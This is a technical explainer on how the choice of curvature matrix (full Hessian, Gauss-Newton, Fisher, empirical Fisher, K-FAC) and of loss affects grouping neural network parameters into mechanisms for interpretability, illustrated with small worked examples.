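# Full Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices for grouping neural network parameters into mechanisms

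## Grouping parameters into mechanisms

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit the data. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Some of its methods look for these computations in the parameters themselves, by assigning parameters, or directions in the space of all parameters, to separate parts of the network called mechanisms. Several of these methods decide what to group together using the curvature of a loss, which is roughly how sharply the network's errors grow when its weights change. More than one matrix is called the curvature, and the choice of matrix can change the resulting groups.

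### Mechanisms in parameters

Most work in the field studies activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a particular input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and, for recurrent networks, trajectories among the things researchers have tried to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations, their units or the transformations between them that produces a given behaviour. With methods of this kind, researchers take an input and ask "what fired and what did it do?", as Christensen and Smith (2025) put it in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

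They are less informative about the weights. Many of them fit simple functions to the steps between a network's layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that these functions have a different form from the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. This difference makes it hard to predict what an edit to the weights would do, or how the network will behave on other data.

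The alternative is to write all the weights as one long vector and look for mechanisms as vectors in the same space. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but they argue that a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while removing the vector would leave the output unchanged on all other inputs. A mechanism in this sense is a part of the network's parameters that carries out one computation and is used on only some inputs.

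Weights can be idle on an input because they respond only to a direction of activation that is absent on that input, or because they feed a ReLU unit (one that outputs zero whenever its input is negative) that is off. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open, in a footnote, whether idle and active weights form mechanisms outside toy networks. There is some evidence for narrow mechanisms in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. When Christensen and Smith suppressed one or two simple slices of the first layer's weights, the model became much less likely to name the right sport for Tiger Woods or Kobe Bryant, while its predictions on unrelated examples hardly changed. However, they started from only two sentences and describe their evaluation as qualitative.

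Because mechanisms are vectors, one weight can belong to several of them. If two weights have the values 3 and 1, for example, one mechanism might contribute (1, 1) and another (2, 0), so the first weight belongs to both. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, call this circuit superposition, where subnetworks share parameter elements or, more generally, have parameter vectors that are not orthogonal. They think real networks are very unlikely to avoid it, because a space with N parameters has room for only N mutually orthogonal vectors.

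But (3, 0) and (0, 1) also add up to the same two weights. The weights alone do not determine the split, so we need a further constraint. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gets one by tying each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it takes in or gives out. Curvature might provide another.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. For squared error on one input, a convenient form is half the square of output minus target. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and second derivatives measure how those slopes change as the parameters change. Arranged in a square table with one row and one column per parameter, the second derivatives form the full Hessian, H. A diagonal entry is the curvature for one parameter changed alone. An off-diagonal entry is a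 coupling, and it measures how much a change in one parameter alters the slope for another. For a small change d in the parameters θ, the quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

A network with two weights in a chain has output p·q·x (own example and arithmetic). Let p = q = 1, with input 1 and target 1. The output matches the target, so the loss and gradient are zero and only the curvature term of the second-order approximation remains. The diagonal entries are q² = 1 and p² = 1, and the coupling is 2pq − 1 = 1. If both weights rise by 0.1, the approximation gives a loss of ½(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.02, and the exact loss is about 0.022. If p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.1, the approximation gives zero, and the exact loss is 0.00005 because the product pq only falls to 0.99.

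These two directions are the eigenvectors of H, the directions that H stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue is the factor by which H scales an eigenvector, and it equals the curvature along that direction, which is 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) therefore calls eigenvectors principal directions and eigenvalues principal curvatures. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) notes that because a Hessian is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors can always be chosen at right angles to each other. Choosing them at right angles is harmless in the algebra but can become a problem when the eigenvectors are interpreted as mechanisms.

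The sign of dᵀHd shows whether the loss curves upwards or downwards along d. A symmetric matrix H is positive semidefinite if dᵀHd is never negative, and indefinite if it is positive for some directions and negative for others. The matrix above is positive semidefinite. If the target changes to 4 while the weights and input stay the same, the output error (output minus target) becomes −3. The diagonal entries are still 1, but the coupling becomes 2 − 4 = −2. The curvature is now 3 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1), so the matrix is indefinite, although nothing inside the network has changed. The negative curvature comes from the residual term, the part of the full Hessian that depends on output errors. The other part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is positive semidefinite for squared error.

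This makes the choice of loss part of the method. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that two networks can have the same training loss and still compute different functions. They instead propose a behavioural loss, the mean squared distance between the original network's outputs and those of the network with changed weights. This loss is never negative and is zero at the original weights, so its Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues.

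A loss over a dataset is usually the mean of the losses on single inputs, and its Hessian is the mean of the per-input matrices. The per-input matrix shows which parameters matter on that input. The averaged matrix no longer records where each contribution came from. A second small network, with output a·x₁ + b·x₂ and squared error, shows the difference on three equally frequent inputs (own arithmetic):

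| Input (x₁, x₂) | Curvature of a | Coupling of a and b | Curvature of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The three per-input matrices show that the network sometimes uses a without b and sometimes b without a, but the last row would look the same if a and b were always active together and less strongly correlated in size.

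### Reading groups from a curvature matrix

The simplest way to use such a matrix is to discard every direction with near-zero curvature and treat the rest as the working part of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) give reasons why trained networks should have many flat directions. For instance, each linear dependence among a layer's activations that holds over the whole dataset leaves as many free directions in parameter space as the next layer has units. At a minimum of the loss, discarding flat directions removes every direction along which the weights can move freely, but it may also remove directions that the network uses, because terms beyond the quadratic one can change the loss even where the curvature is zero.

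A more practical difficulty is that whether curvature is "close to zero" depends on how often the data use a mechanism. Suppose that input (1, 0) makes up 99% of the data and input (0, 1) the remaining 1%. The averaged curvature of a is then 0.99 and that of b is 0.01, although b matters as much on its own input as a does on its own. A similar effect occurs in real models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) computed an approximate averaged curvature for the weights of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and removed the flattest directions. The model recited less training text verbatim, as intended, but factual recall and arithmetic also got worse. Their explanation is that each memorised passage curves the loss sharply but in its own direction, so the removed directions were nearly flat on average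 because they were rarely used.

One can go further than sorting directions into used and unused, and treat each eigenvector as a mechanism. Merullo and colleagues come close to this when they order eigenvectors from high to low curvature and relate parts of that order to kinds of behaviour. In one layer, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% stronger on memorised text than on other text, while activations along the top tenth were 26% stronger on the other text. These are broad bands of directions. Treating single eigenvectors as mechanisms also requires the mechanisms to be orthogonal, which circuit superposition rules out, and the eigenvalues to differ. If the second network receives inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, its averaged matrix has ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so every direction is an eigenvector. When input (1, 1) is added, as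 in the table, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with curvatures 1 and 1/3. Both mix a with b, so neither is the weight that the network uses on input (1, 0).

Clustering keeps the parameters as they are and groups those with strong couplings. Because raw couplings depend on the scale of the parameters, one normally divides each by the curvatures of the pair:

normalised coupling of i and j = |Hᵢⱼ| / √(Hᵢᵢ Hⱼⱼ).

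In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) applied this normalisation to several similarity measures, including a loss Hessian taken over hidden units rather than weights. They then searched for the division into clusters with high similarity within clusters and low similarity between them. Applied to parameters, the approach assumes that each parameter belongs to one mechanism, or at least that the weights have already been split into pieces that each belong to one. It also assumes that pairwise couplings contain enough information to recover the groups.

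Lange and colleagues give the formula's range as 0 to 1, which is guaranteed if the matrix is positive semidefinite. An indefinite matrix can give values outside this range. For example, the two-weight chain with target 4 has a normalised coupling of 2. Their Hessian measure also sums over inputs before taking the absolute value, so couplings of opposite sign on different inputs can cancel before clustering.

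### Three grouping errors

A hidden direction is a parameter direction that changes the outputs but has zero curvature in the averaged matrix, so a method that discards flat directions will wrongly count it as unused. A single-input example comes from a loss that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, w₁²w₂² at the point where both weights are zero. This is the behavioural loss of a network with output w₁·w₂. All its second derivatives are zero at that point, and changing either weight alone does not change the output. Changing both to 0.5 raises the output to 0.25 and the loss to 0.0625 (own arithmetic).

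In a false split, a method reports one mechanism as several. The chain p·q·x should count as one mechanism, because setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. With p = q = 1, input 1 and target 2, the coupling in the full Hessian is 2 − 2 = 0, so clustering would put the two weights in separate groups. With target 1, the normalised coupling was 1, so clustering would have kept them together.

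A false merge is the reverse: a method reports several mechanisms as one. In the table, a and b have a normalised coupling of (1/3)/(2/3) = ½. A method that joins parameters whose coupling is above 0.4, for example, will put them in one group, even though each works without the other on a third of the inputs.

Whether that last result is an error depends on the definition of a mechanism, and the field has not agreed on one. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they approach the question without strong presuppositions, and work from the idea that parameters many inputs use together may be part of the same mechanism. By this criterion, a and b are two mechanisms. Parameters could also be grouped by their effect on the output. Both a and b feed the same output, and a unit change in either moves it equally far when that parameter's input is 1, so by this criterion the merge is correct.

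The two criteria also produce different groupings in trained networks. Lange and colleagues trained over 300 small networks to classify handwritten digits and clustered the hidden units of each, using some measures based on how the units responded to inputs and others based on how they affected outputs or the loss. Measures of the same kind usually gave similar clusters, but the two kinds gave very different ones, which the researchers had not expected. The difference remained in wider and deeper networks. The study grouped units, not weights, and the digit task may not have very meaningful modules to find, so the size of the disagreement may be different in language models.

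Reproducing the network's behaviour is not enough to show that a proposed group is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits replicated the same behaviour, and in which a single circuit allowed several interpretations. A grouping is therefore right or wrong only relative to a stated criterion, and the choice of criterion can completely determine the result. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped the same components of small networks by joint use on the same inputs and by similarity of output effect. Grouping by joint use recovered the known mechanisms almost perfectly, while grouping by output effect did no better than chance.

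## The Hessian as a Gauss-Newton term plus a residual term

In the two-weight chain of the previous section, changing only the target made the curvature along one direction negative, because of the residual term. Applying the chain rule to the loss produces this term, which the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out.

### Applying the chain rule twice

For a single input with label y, the network maps its parameters θ to outputs f₁, …, f_K, and the loss ℓ(f, y) maps the outputs and the label to one number. Let J be the matrix of output derivatives, Jₖᵢ = ∂fₖ/∂θᵢ, with one row per output and one column per parameter. Let g be the output error, gₖ = ∂ℓ/∂fₖ (from here on, g no longer stands for the parameter gradient). Let A be the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, Aₖₗ = ∂²ℓ/∂fₖ∂fₗ.

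A parameter affects the loss only through the outputs, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θᵢ = Σₖ gₖ Jₖᵢ.

Both factors in this sum depend on the parameters. When θⱼ changes, the outputs move, and gₖ changes at the rate Σₗ Aₖₗ Jₗⱼ. The output derivative Jₖᵢ changes at the rate ∂²fₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The product rule therefore gives two sums:

Hᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ Jₖᵢ Aₖₗ Jₗⱼ + Σₖ gₖ ∂²fₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

or, in matrix form,

H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ gₖ∇²fₖ.

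JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the sum after it is the residual term. Many papers call JᵀAJ the "generalised Gauss-Newton matrix" when the loss is not squared error. The residual term has no settled name. In *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call it the Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix and note that earlier work called it the functional Hessian.

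We can also get the Gauss-Newton matrix by replacing the network with its linear approximation, f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd, before differentiating. This sets the network's second derivatives to zero. They appear only in the residual term, so that term disappears, while the loss keeps its curvature A. As Dauphin and colleagues point out, the Gauss-Newton matrix contains only first-order information about the network.

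This limits how well the Gauss-Newton matrix can group parameters on a single input. If the network has one output, the coupling of parameters i and j is A·Jᵢ·Jⱼ and their own curvatures are A·Jᵢ² and A·Jⱼ². The normalised coupling from the previous section is therefore exactly 1 for every pair of parameters that both affect the output (own arithmetic). The matrix separates parameters that affect the output on this input from those that do not, but it cannot divide the ones that do into groups. A finer grouping requires several outputs or a comparison across inputs.

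### Why only one of the terms has a fixed sign

For a parameter change d, the Gauss-Newton curvature is dᵀJᵀAJd = vᵀAv, where v = Jd is the first-order change in the outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, A is positive semidefinite, so this curvature is nonnegative for every d and the Gauss-Newton matrix is positive semidefinite too.

For squared error, ½Σₖ(fₖ − yₖ)², A is the identity matrix, so vᵀAv is the squared length of v. This length is zero only if the parameter change leaves every output unchanged to first order.

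For classification, the outputs are usually logits, unnormalised scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities σₖ = exp(fₖ)/Σₗ exp(fₗ). The cross-entropy loss is −log σ_y, where y is the correct class. Differentiating twice gives A = diag(σ) − σσᵀ, and therefore

vᵀAv = Σₖ σₖvₖ² − (Σₖ σₖvₖ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of vₖ when we draw the class k with probability σₖ, and a variance is never negative. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* by writing A as a matrix multiplied by its own transpose.

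In this formula, cross-entropy curvature also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the loss has curvature σ(1 − σ) in each logit, where σ is the probability of one class. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided, 0.09 when it gives one class 90% probability and 0.0099 when it gives one class 99% (own arithmetic). A weight that moves the logits equally far on two inputs can have about 25 times as much curvature on one input as on the other. A threshold for "unused" parameters has to allow for this, even when the matrix comes from a single input.

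The residual term need not be positive semidefinite. Its weights are the output errors, which are f − y for squared error and σ − onehot(y) for cross-entropy, where onehot(y) has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The squared-error weight is positive when the output is above the label and negative when it is below. Under cross-entropy, every input produces weights of both signs because the error is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. The residual term therefore subtracts the correct class's weighted second derivatives and adds those of the other classes. The matrices ∇²fₖ can themselves be positive in some directions and negative in others.

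Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, observes that the Gauss-Newton matrix also misses any positive curvature that comes from the network function rather than the loss. The matrix is therefore not an upper bound on the curvature.

The Gauss-Newton matrix depends on where we draw the line between the network and the loss. In an extreme example from *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019), the network outputs its parameters unchanged and the loss does all the computing. Linearising the network then changes nothing, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the full Hessian. For classifiers, the practical choice is whether to count the softmax as part of the network or the loss. Martens follows an earlier recommendation to put it in the loss, which leaves less of the computation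 to linearise and brings the matrix slightly closer to the Hessian. The formulas above use this convention, with logits as the network's outputs.

### One computation with two labels

Both terms can be written out in full for the two-weight chain (own example and arithmetic). Its weights are u and v, its output is f = u·v·x, and the loss is ½(f − y)². Both weights equal 1. The input x is always 1, and the label y is 0 half of the time and 2 the other half.

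The output is 1 in both cases. The output derivatives are ∂f/∂u = v·x = 1 and ∂f/∂v = u·x = 1, and A = 1, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] whatever the label. The network's own second derivatives are also the same for both labels. The output is linear in u alone and in v alone, so the diagonal entries of ∇²f are zero, while ∂²f/∂u∂v = x = 1. The output error is 1 − 0 = 1 for the first label and 1 − 2 = −1 for the other, and it multiplies ∇²f:

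| Quantity | Label 0 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output error | 1 | −1 |
| Gauss-Newton matrix | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
| Residual term | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | [[0, −1], [−1, 0]] |
| Full Hessian | [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Normalised coupling in the full Hessian | 2 | 0 |
| Full curvature along (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Full curvature along (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The network does the same thing in both columns, but a method that groups weights by their couplings in the full per-input Hessian would join u and v for label 0 and separate them for label 2, which is the false split from the previous section. The Gauss-Newton matrix gives a normalised coupling of 1 in both cases.

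A small step shows where the difference comes from. As before, raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 reduces the output to 0.99, whatever the label. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.490 with label 0, and rises from 0.5 to about 0.510 with label 2. The full Hessian captures these changes correctly, but their sign depends on whether the label is below or above the output, which is not a property of the mechanism.

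The residual term can help with grouping because it includes ∇²f, the second derivatives of the output, which contain information about how parameters work together that the Gauss-Newton matrix discards. For example, on input (1, 1), the additive network a·x₁ + b·x₂ from the previous section has the same Gauss-Newton matrix as the chain, [[1, 1], [1, 1]], although a and b add their contributions while u and v multiply theirs. The second derivatives distinguish the two networks because ∂²f/∂u∂v is 1 in the chain and ∂²f/∂a∂b is 0 in the additive network. However, the loss Hessian only provides ∇²f multiplied by the output error, which can reverse its sign, enlarge it, or remove it when the network's output is correct. A method could instead compute ∇²f directly, without any labels.

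The arguments for and against dropping the residual term mostly concern training, so they only partly apply to grouping. Martens argues that curvature from the network function is less trustworthy over larger distances than curvature from the loss, and reports that several researchers found the Gauss-Newton matrix to work much better than the Hessian for optimising neural networks. Dauphin and colleagues trained image classifiers with two activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GELU, and both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They then added a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings the full Hessian into the training updates. As they strengthened the penalty over a similar range for both functions, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU. They attribute this to the residual term, which differs greatly between the two functions. To test this explanation, they gave ReLU an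 artificial second derivative and removed GELU's, and the effectiveness of the penalty changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the residual term can affect training, but not that it helps to identify mechanisms.

### The Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix gets rid of the dataset's labels in a different way, by treating the network as a probability model. A classifier already gives each label a probability. For squared error, we can read the output f as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, because the negative log-probability of a label y is then ½(f − y)² plus a constant. For one input, the Fisher matrix is

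F = E[∇log p(ŷ) ∇log p(ŷ)ᵀ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and we draw the label ŷ from the network's own predicted distribution. The averaged Fisher matrix is the mean of these per-input matrices over the data. An outer product of a vector with itself is positive semidefinite, so the Fisher matrix is too.

In both of the standard cases, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Let ĝ be the output error for a drawn label ŷ. The gradient of log p(ŷ) is −Jᵀĝ, and J does not depend on the label, so

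F = Jᵀ E[ĝĝᵀ] J.

We still need to show that E[ĝĝᵀ] = A. For squared error, ĝ = f − ŷ, and ĝ averages to zero because f is the mean of the distribution we draw ŷ from. For cross-entropy, ĝ = σ − onehot(ŷ), which also averages to zero because onehot(ŷ) has mean σ. The mean of ĝĝᵀ is therefore the covariance of the drawn label. This covariance equals A in both cases, since it is the identity matrix for a normal distribution with variance 1 and diag(σ) − σσᵀ for a one-hot class label. If the normal distribution had variance s² instead, the Fisher matrix would be the squared-error Gauss-Newton matrix divided by s².

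Because ĝₖ averages to zero over the network's own labels, averaging the full Hessian over those labels removes the residual term: Σₖ E[ĝₖ]∇²fₖ = 0. The Gauss-Newton term stays the same, because A does not depend on the label for these losses. Dauphin and colleagues use this to explain why the Fisher matrix does not contain the network's second derivatives, even though it equals an expected Hessian.

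Martens proves that the equality also holds for all exponential families (a large class that includes the normal and categorical distributions) as long as the network's outputs are the family's natural parameters, which for a classifier are its logits. It fails in his example of a network that predicts both the mean and the log-variance of a normal distribution. With predicted mean 0, predicted log-variance 0 and label 2, the curvature of the loss in these two outputs is [[1, 2], [2, 2]], which is indefinite. The Gauss-Newton construction needs a convex loss, so it can't be used here. The Fisher matrix can still be used, and its inner matrix at that point is [[1, 0], [0, ½]] (own arithmetic).

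The Fisher matrix suits the study of mechanisms for a more direct reason, which is that it describes how strongly a small parameter change alters the network's predictions, regardless of whether those predictions are correct. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small parameter change d, the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and changed networks is approximately ½dᵀFd. The Fisher matrix F is therefore the Hessian, at the original weights, of a behavioural loss that measures distance by KL divergence. In the two-weight example, F is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and replacing the labels 0 and 2 with any others would not change it.

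### The empirical Fisher matrix

Many programs that claim to compute a Fisher matrix use the real labels from the dataset instead of labels drawn from the network. In machine learning, this matrix goes by the name of empirical Fisher. For one input it is

Jᵀ g gᵀ J,

with g the actual output error. It is positive semidefinite and cheap, since it needs only the gradients that training computes anyway. But it contains a single real error where the Fisher matrix contains an average over possible errors. Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is therefore not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, despite its name.

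For squared error with one output, the empirical Fisher is the Gauss-Newton matrix multiplied by the squared output error. As the network fits its data better, the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero while the Fisher matrix does not. Martens shows this with a one-parameter network with output θ and label 0. The Fisher matrix is always 1, but the empirical Fisher is θ², so it overestimates the Fisher matrix by a factor of 9 at θ = 3 and underestimates it by a factor of 100 at θ = 0.1.

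A grouping method based on the empirical Fisher may therefore count a mechanism as unused because it works well. If the network is right on every input that needs the mechanism, the gradients on those inputs are close to zero, and so is the mechanism's curvature. Parameters involved in the network's mistakes will have larger curvature.

This problem does not appear in the two-weight example because of the labels chosen. The output errors are 1 and −1, which both square to 1, so the empirical Fisher is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] for each label and equals the Fisher matrix. With labels 0 and 3, the errors would be 1 and −2, and the empirical Fisher would be four times as large for label 3 as for label 0. If the label were always 1, the empirical Fisher would be zero, although the network would still be using both weights (own arithmetic).

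Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher matrix as the model fits the data well only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. They consider both conditions unlikely to hold in practice. They also show that high accuracy does not guarantee that the two matrices agree, using logistic regression, a linear classifier that implicitly assumes both classes of data are spread out in the same way. When the data met this assumption, the matrices agreed closely at the minimum of the loss, with an accuracy of 73%. The empirical Fisher could be badly wrong when the data violated the assumption, even though accuracy was at least 85%. These counterexamples are deliberately simple, so they do not show how large the discrepancy is in a language model.

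The empirical Fisher can also be defended as a Gauss-Newton matrix. If we treat the probability b of the correct label as the network's output and −log b as the loss, the loss has first derivative −1/b and second derivative 1/b², the square of the first. JᵀAJ is then the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, which is the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this is a poor way to split the computation into network and loss. The Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the Hessian well when the output error is small, but here that error is −1/b, which can't reach zero however well the network fits.

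The mistake is easy to miss because the terminology is inconsistent. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that combines observed inputs with the model's own labels, which machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. Some machine-learning papers also use "the Fisher" for the matrix with real labels. Anyone who compares two curvature-based groupings should therefore check where the labels came from. Saving computation is a weak reason to use real labels, because drawing a single label per input from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation, as Kunstner and colleagues note.

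### K-FAC

Even the correct matrix is too large to store for most networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the curvature matrix for that layer alone has 10¹² entries. The usual remedy is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) developed to speed up training.

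K-FAC uses the simple form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the vector of activations entering the layer, and let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sums that the layer computes from them. On one input, the gradient for the weight from incoming unit i to outgoing unit j is aᵢbⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is therefore an average of four factors, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

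E[aᵢ aₖ bⱼ bₗ] ≈ E[aᵢ aₖ] · E[bⱼ bₗ].

For the whole layer, the approximation is the Kronecker product of E[aaᵀ] and E[bbᵀ], the matrix that contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. For the layer above, we only need to store two matrices with a million entries each. Martens and Grosse draw the labels for E[bbᵀ] from the network's predictions, so the original K-FAC approximates the true Fisher matrix. Dangel and colleagues explain that the same construction works for the empirical Fisher, so readers can't tell from the name "K-FAC" alone which matrix a study has approximated.

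The approximation is exact if products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. Martens and Grosse do not expect this independence to hold under any realistic assumptions, but they argue that the approximation is still fairly accurate in practice. As evidence, they show that it reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units.

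Coarse structure may be enough for choosing a training step. Grouping is a harder test, because independence fails whenever different mechanisms are active on different inputs. Consider a layer with two inputs and two ReLU units whose values add up to the output (own example and arithmetic). Each input has weight 1 to its own unit and weight −1 to the other unit. On input (1, 0), only unit 1 is on, and on input (0, 1), only unit 2 is on. If both inputs are equally frequent and the loss is squared error, the curvatures are:

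| Weight | Fisher matrix | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to unit 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Input 1 to unit 2 | 0 | ¼ |
| Input 2 to unit 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Input 2 to unit 2 | ½ | ¼ |

In the Fisher matrix, two of the four weights have curvature and two do not. K-FAC gives all four the same value. Its factors include how often each input is active and how often each unit has a gradient, which is half of the time in each case, but they do not include the fact that input 1 and unit 1 are active together, which a grouping method needs.

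K-FAC also usually leaves out the couplings between layers. Martens and Grosse justify this for the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is what an optimiser uses. In their test network, the large entries of the inverse were within layers and between neighbouring layers. The Fisher matrix itself did not have this structure, and they describe the version without cross-layer couplings as a rather poor approximation of it. A grouping method uses the matrix rather than its inverse, so it is affected by the poor approximation, and their justification does not apply. In the chain u·v·x, the two weights lie in different layers, so K-FAC without cross-layer couplings gives the identity matrix and splits the mechanism for every label, as the full Hessian does for label 2.

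## When the residual term is zero and how large it can be

For one input, the residual term is Σₖ gₖ∇²fₖ, the sum over outputs of each output's error times its second derivatives. If either factor is zero for every output, the full Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, and a grouping method gives the same result with both. The term can also average to zero when its values for different labels cancel.

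### Linear outputs, exact fits and correct probabilities

The second derivatives are zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters. This is true of the additive network a·x₁ + b·x₂, and of the last linear layer of a deep network if the other layers are fixed. A deep network is not linear in all its parameters, but a very wide one can come close. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), the network must be wide relative to the complexity of the data, with a suitable initialisation and a small learning rate. Its outputs then stay close to their linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training. Dauphin and colleagues associate the residual term with learning new features. Very wide networks in this regime hardly learn new features, so they may be a poor guide to networks that have learned mechanisms.

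The other factor, the output error, is zero on every example if the network fits all its labels exactly, which makes the residual term zero. A zero gradient does not guarantee that the residual term is zero. In the chain u·v·x with both weights at zero, input 1 and label 1, the gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix are both zero, but the full Hessian is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]] and consists entirely of the residual term (own arithmetic).

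With squared error, a network with enough parameters can reach an exact fit. With cross-entropy it cannot, because the probability of the correct class only reaches 1 when the logits are infinite. The errors do become small, but the Gauss-Newton matrix shrinks along with them. Suppose that the chain is a two-class classifier whose output is the logit of the correct class, with input 1 and u = v (own example and arithmetic):

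| Probability of the correct class | Gauss-Newton coupling | Residual coupling | Normalised coupling in the full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.198 | −0.100 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.045 | −0.010 | 0.78 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.86 |

The normalised coupling in the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1 in every row. Adding the residual term, which gives the full Hessian, lowers the coupling by about a seventh even when the classifier is 99.9% confident. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix would produce the same groups in a classifier.

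Labels are often uncertain, so even a perfect model makes errors on single examples. If the predictions match the true distribution of labels at each input, these errors and the residual term both average to zero over the labels. The Fisher matrix lacks the residual term for the same reason, except that its labels are drawn from the network instead of the data. For squared error, the output only needs to equal the mean label. The two-label chain in the previous section satisfies this condition, since its output is 1 and its labels are 0 and 2, but its residual term is not zero for either label alone.

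The predictions must be right at each input, which is more than calibration requires. For example, a classifier might give one class a probability of 70% on all inputs when the true probability is 90% on half of them and 50% on the rest (own example). The classifier is calibrated, because the class occurs 70% of the time. But its mean output error is −0.2 on the first half of the inputs and 0.2 on the second, and these errors multiply different second derivatives. Most datasets also contain only one label per input, so averaging over the data would leave some of the residual term even if the probabilities were perfect.

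### The behavioural loss

Researchers studying a finished network can choose which loss to differentiate, even though they cannot control how well the network fits its labels. The behavioural loss uses the original network's outputs as targets, so at the original parameters θ* every output error is zero on every input, not just on average. This holds whether or not training reached a minimum.

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this loss to count how many parameters a network's computation needs. They started from singular learning theory, which studies how quickly the region of parameter space below a loss limit shrinks as the limit falls. The region shrinks more slowly if many parameters can vary freely. This method has two problems when used with the training loss. Unless the network has reached the best possible loss, the region can contain networks that compute different functions but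 perform equally well on average. The theory also requires a local minimum, while researchers often want to interpret networks that have not reached one.

The additive network shows that networks with equal loss can compute different functions (own example and arithmetic). Let inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) be equally frequent, both with label 0. With a = 1 and b = 0, the network outputs 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. With a = 0 and b = 1, the outputs are swapped. The mean training loss is 0.25 whenever a² + b² = 1, so we can move from one network to the other along this circle without changing the loss.

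Bushnaq and colleagues define the behavioural loss over n inputs as

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

In the example, the loss rises from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second because both outputs change by 1. The loss is zero only if the two networks' outputs agree on every input in the dataset, though they could still differ on other inputs. The choice of squared distance was arbitrary, since Bushnaq and colleagues only need a loss that is never negative and is zero exactly when all outputs agree. They suggest the KL divergence for language models.

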